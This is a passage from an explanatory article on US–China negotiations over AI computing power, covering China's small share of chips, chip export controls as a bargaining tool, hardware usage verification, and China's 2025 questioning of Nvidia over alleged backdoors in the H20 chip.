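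The two countries would also start from unequal positions. In the Epoch AI data, Chinese owners account for about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips, or between 5% and 6%. Chinese leaders could reasonably see a freeze on computing as a way to preserve America's lead. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in 1946, when the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs only after international controls were in place.

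Access to chips might also be a bargaining tool. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some of these broad bans. China would get better hardware in exchange for giving the United States some assurance about what it was used for.

China has already shown suspicion of American hardware that might report on its users. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed compulsory location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The two countries would find it easier to accept monitoring devices that both had designed and could take apart, but nobody has built such devices yet.
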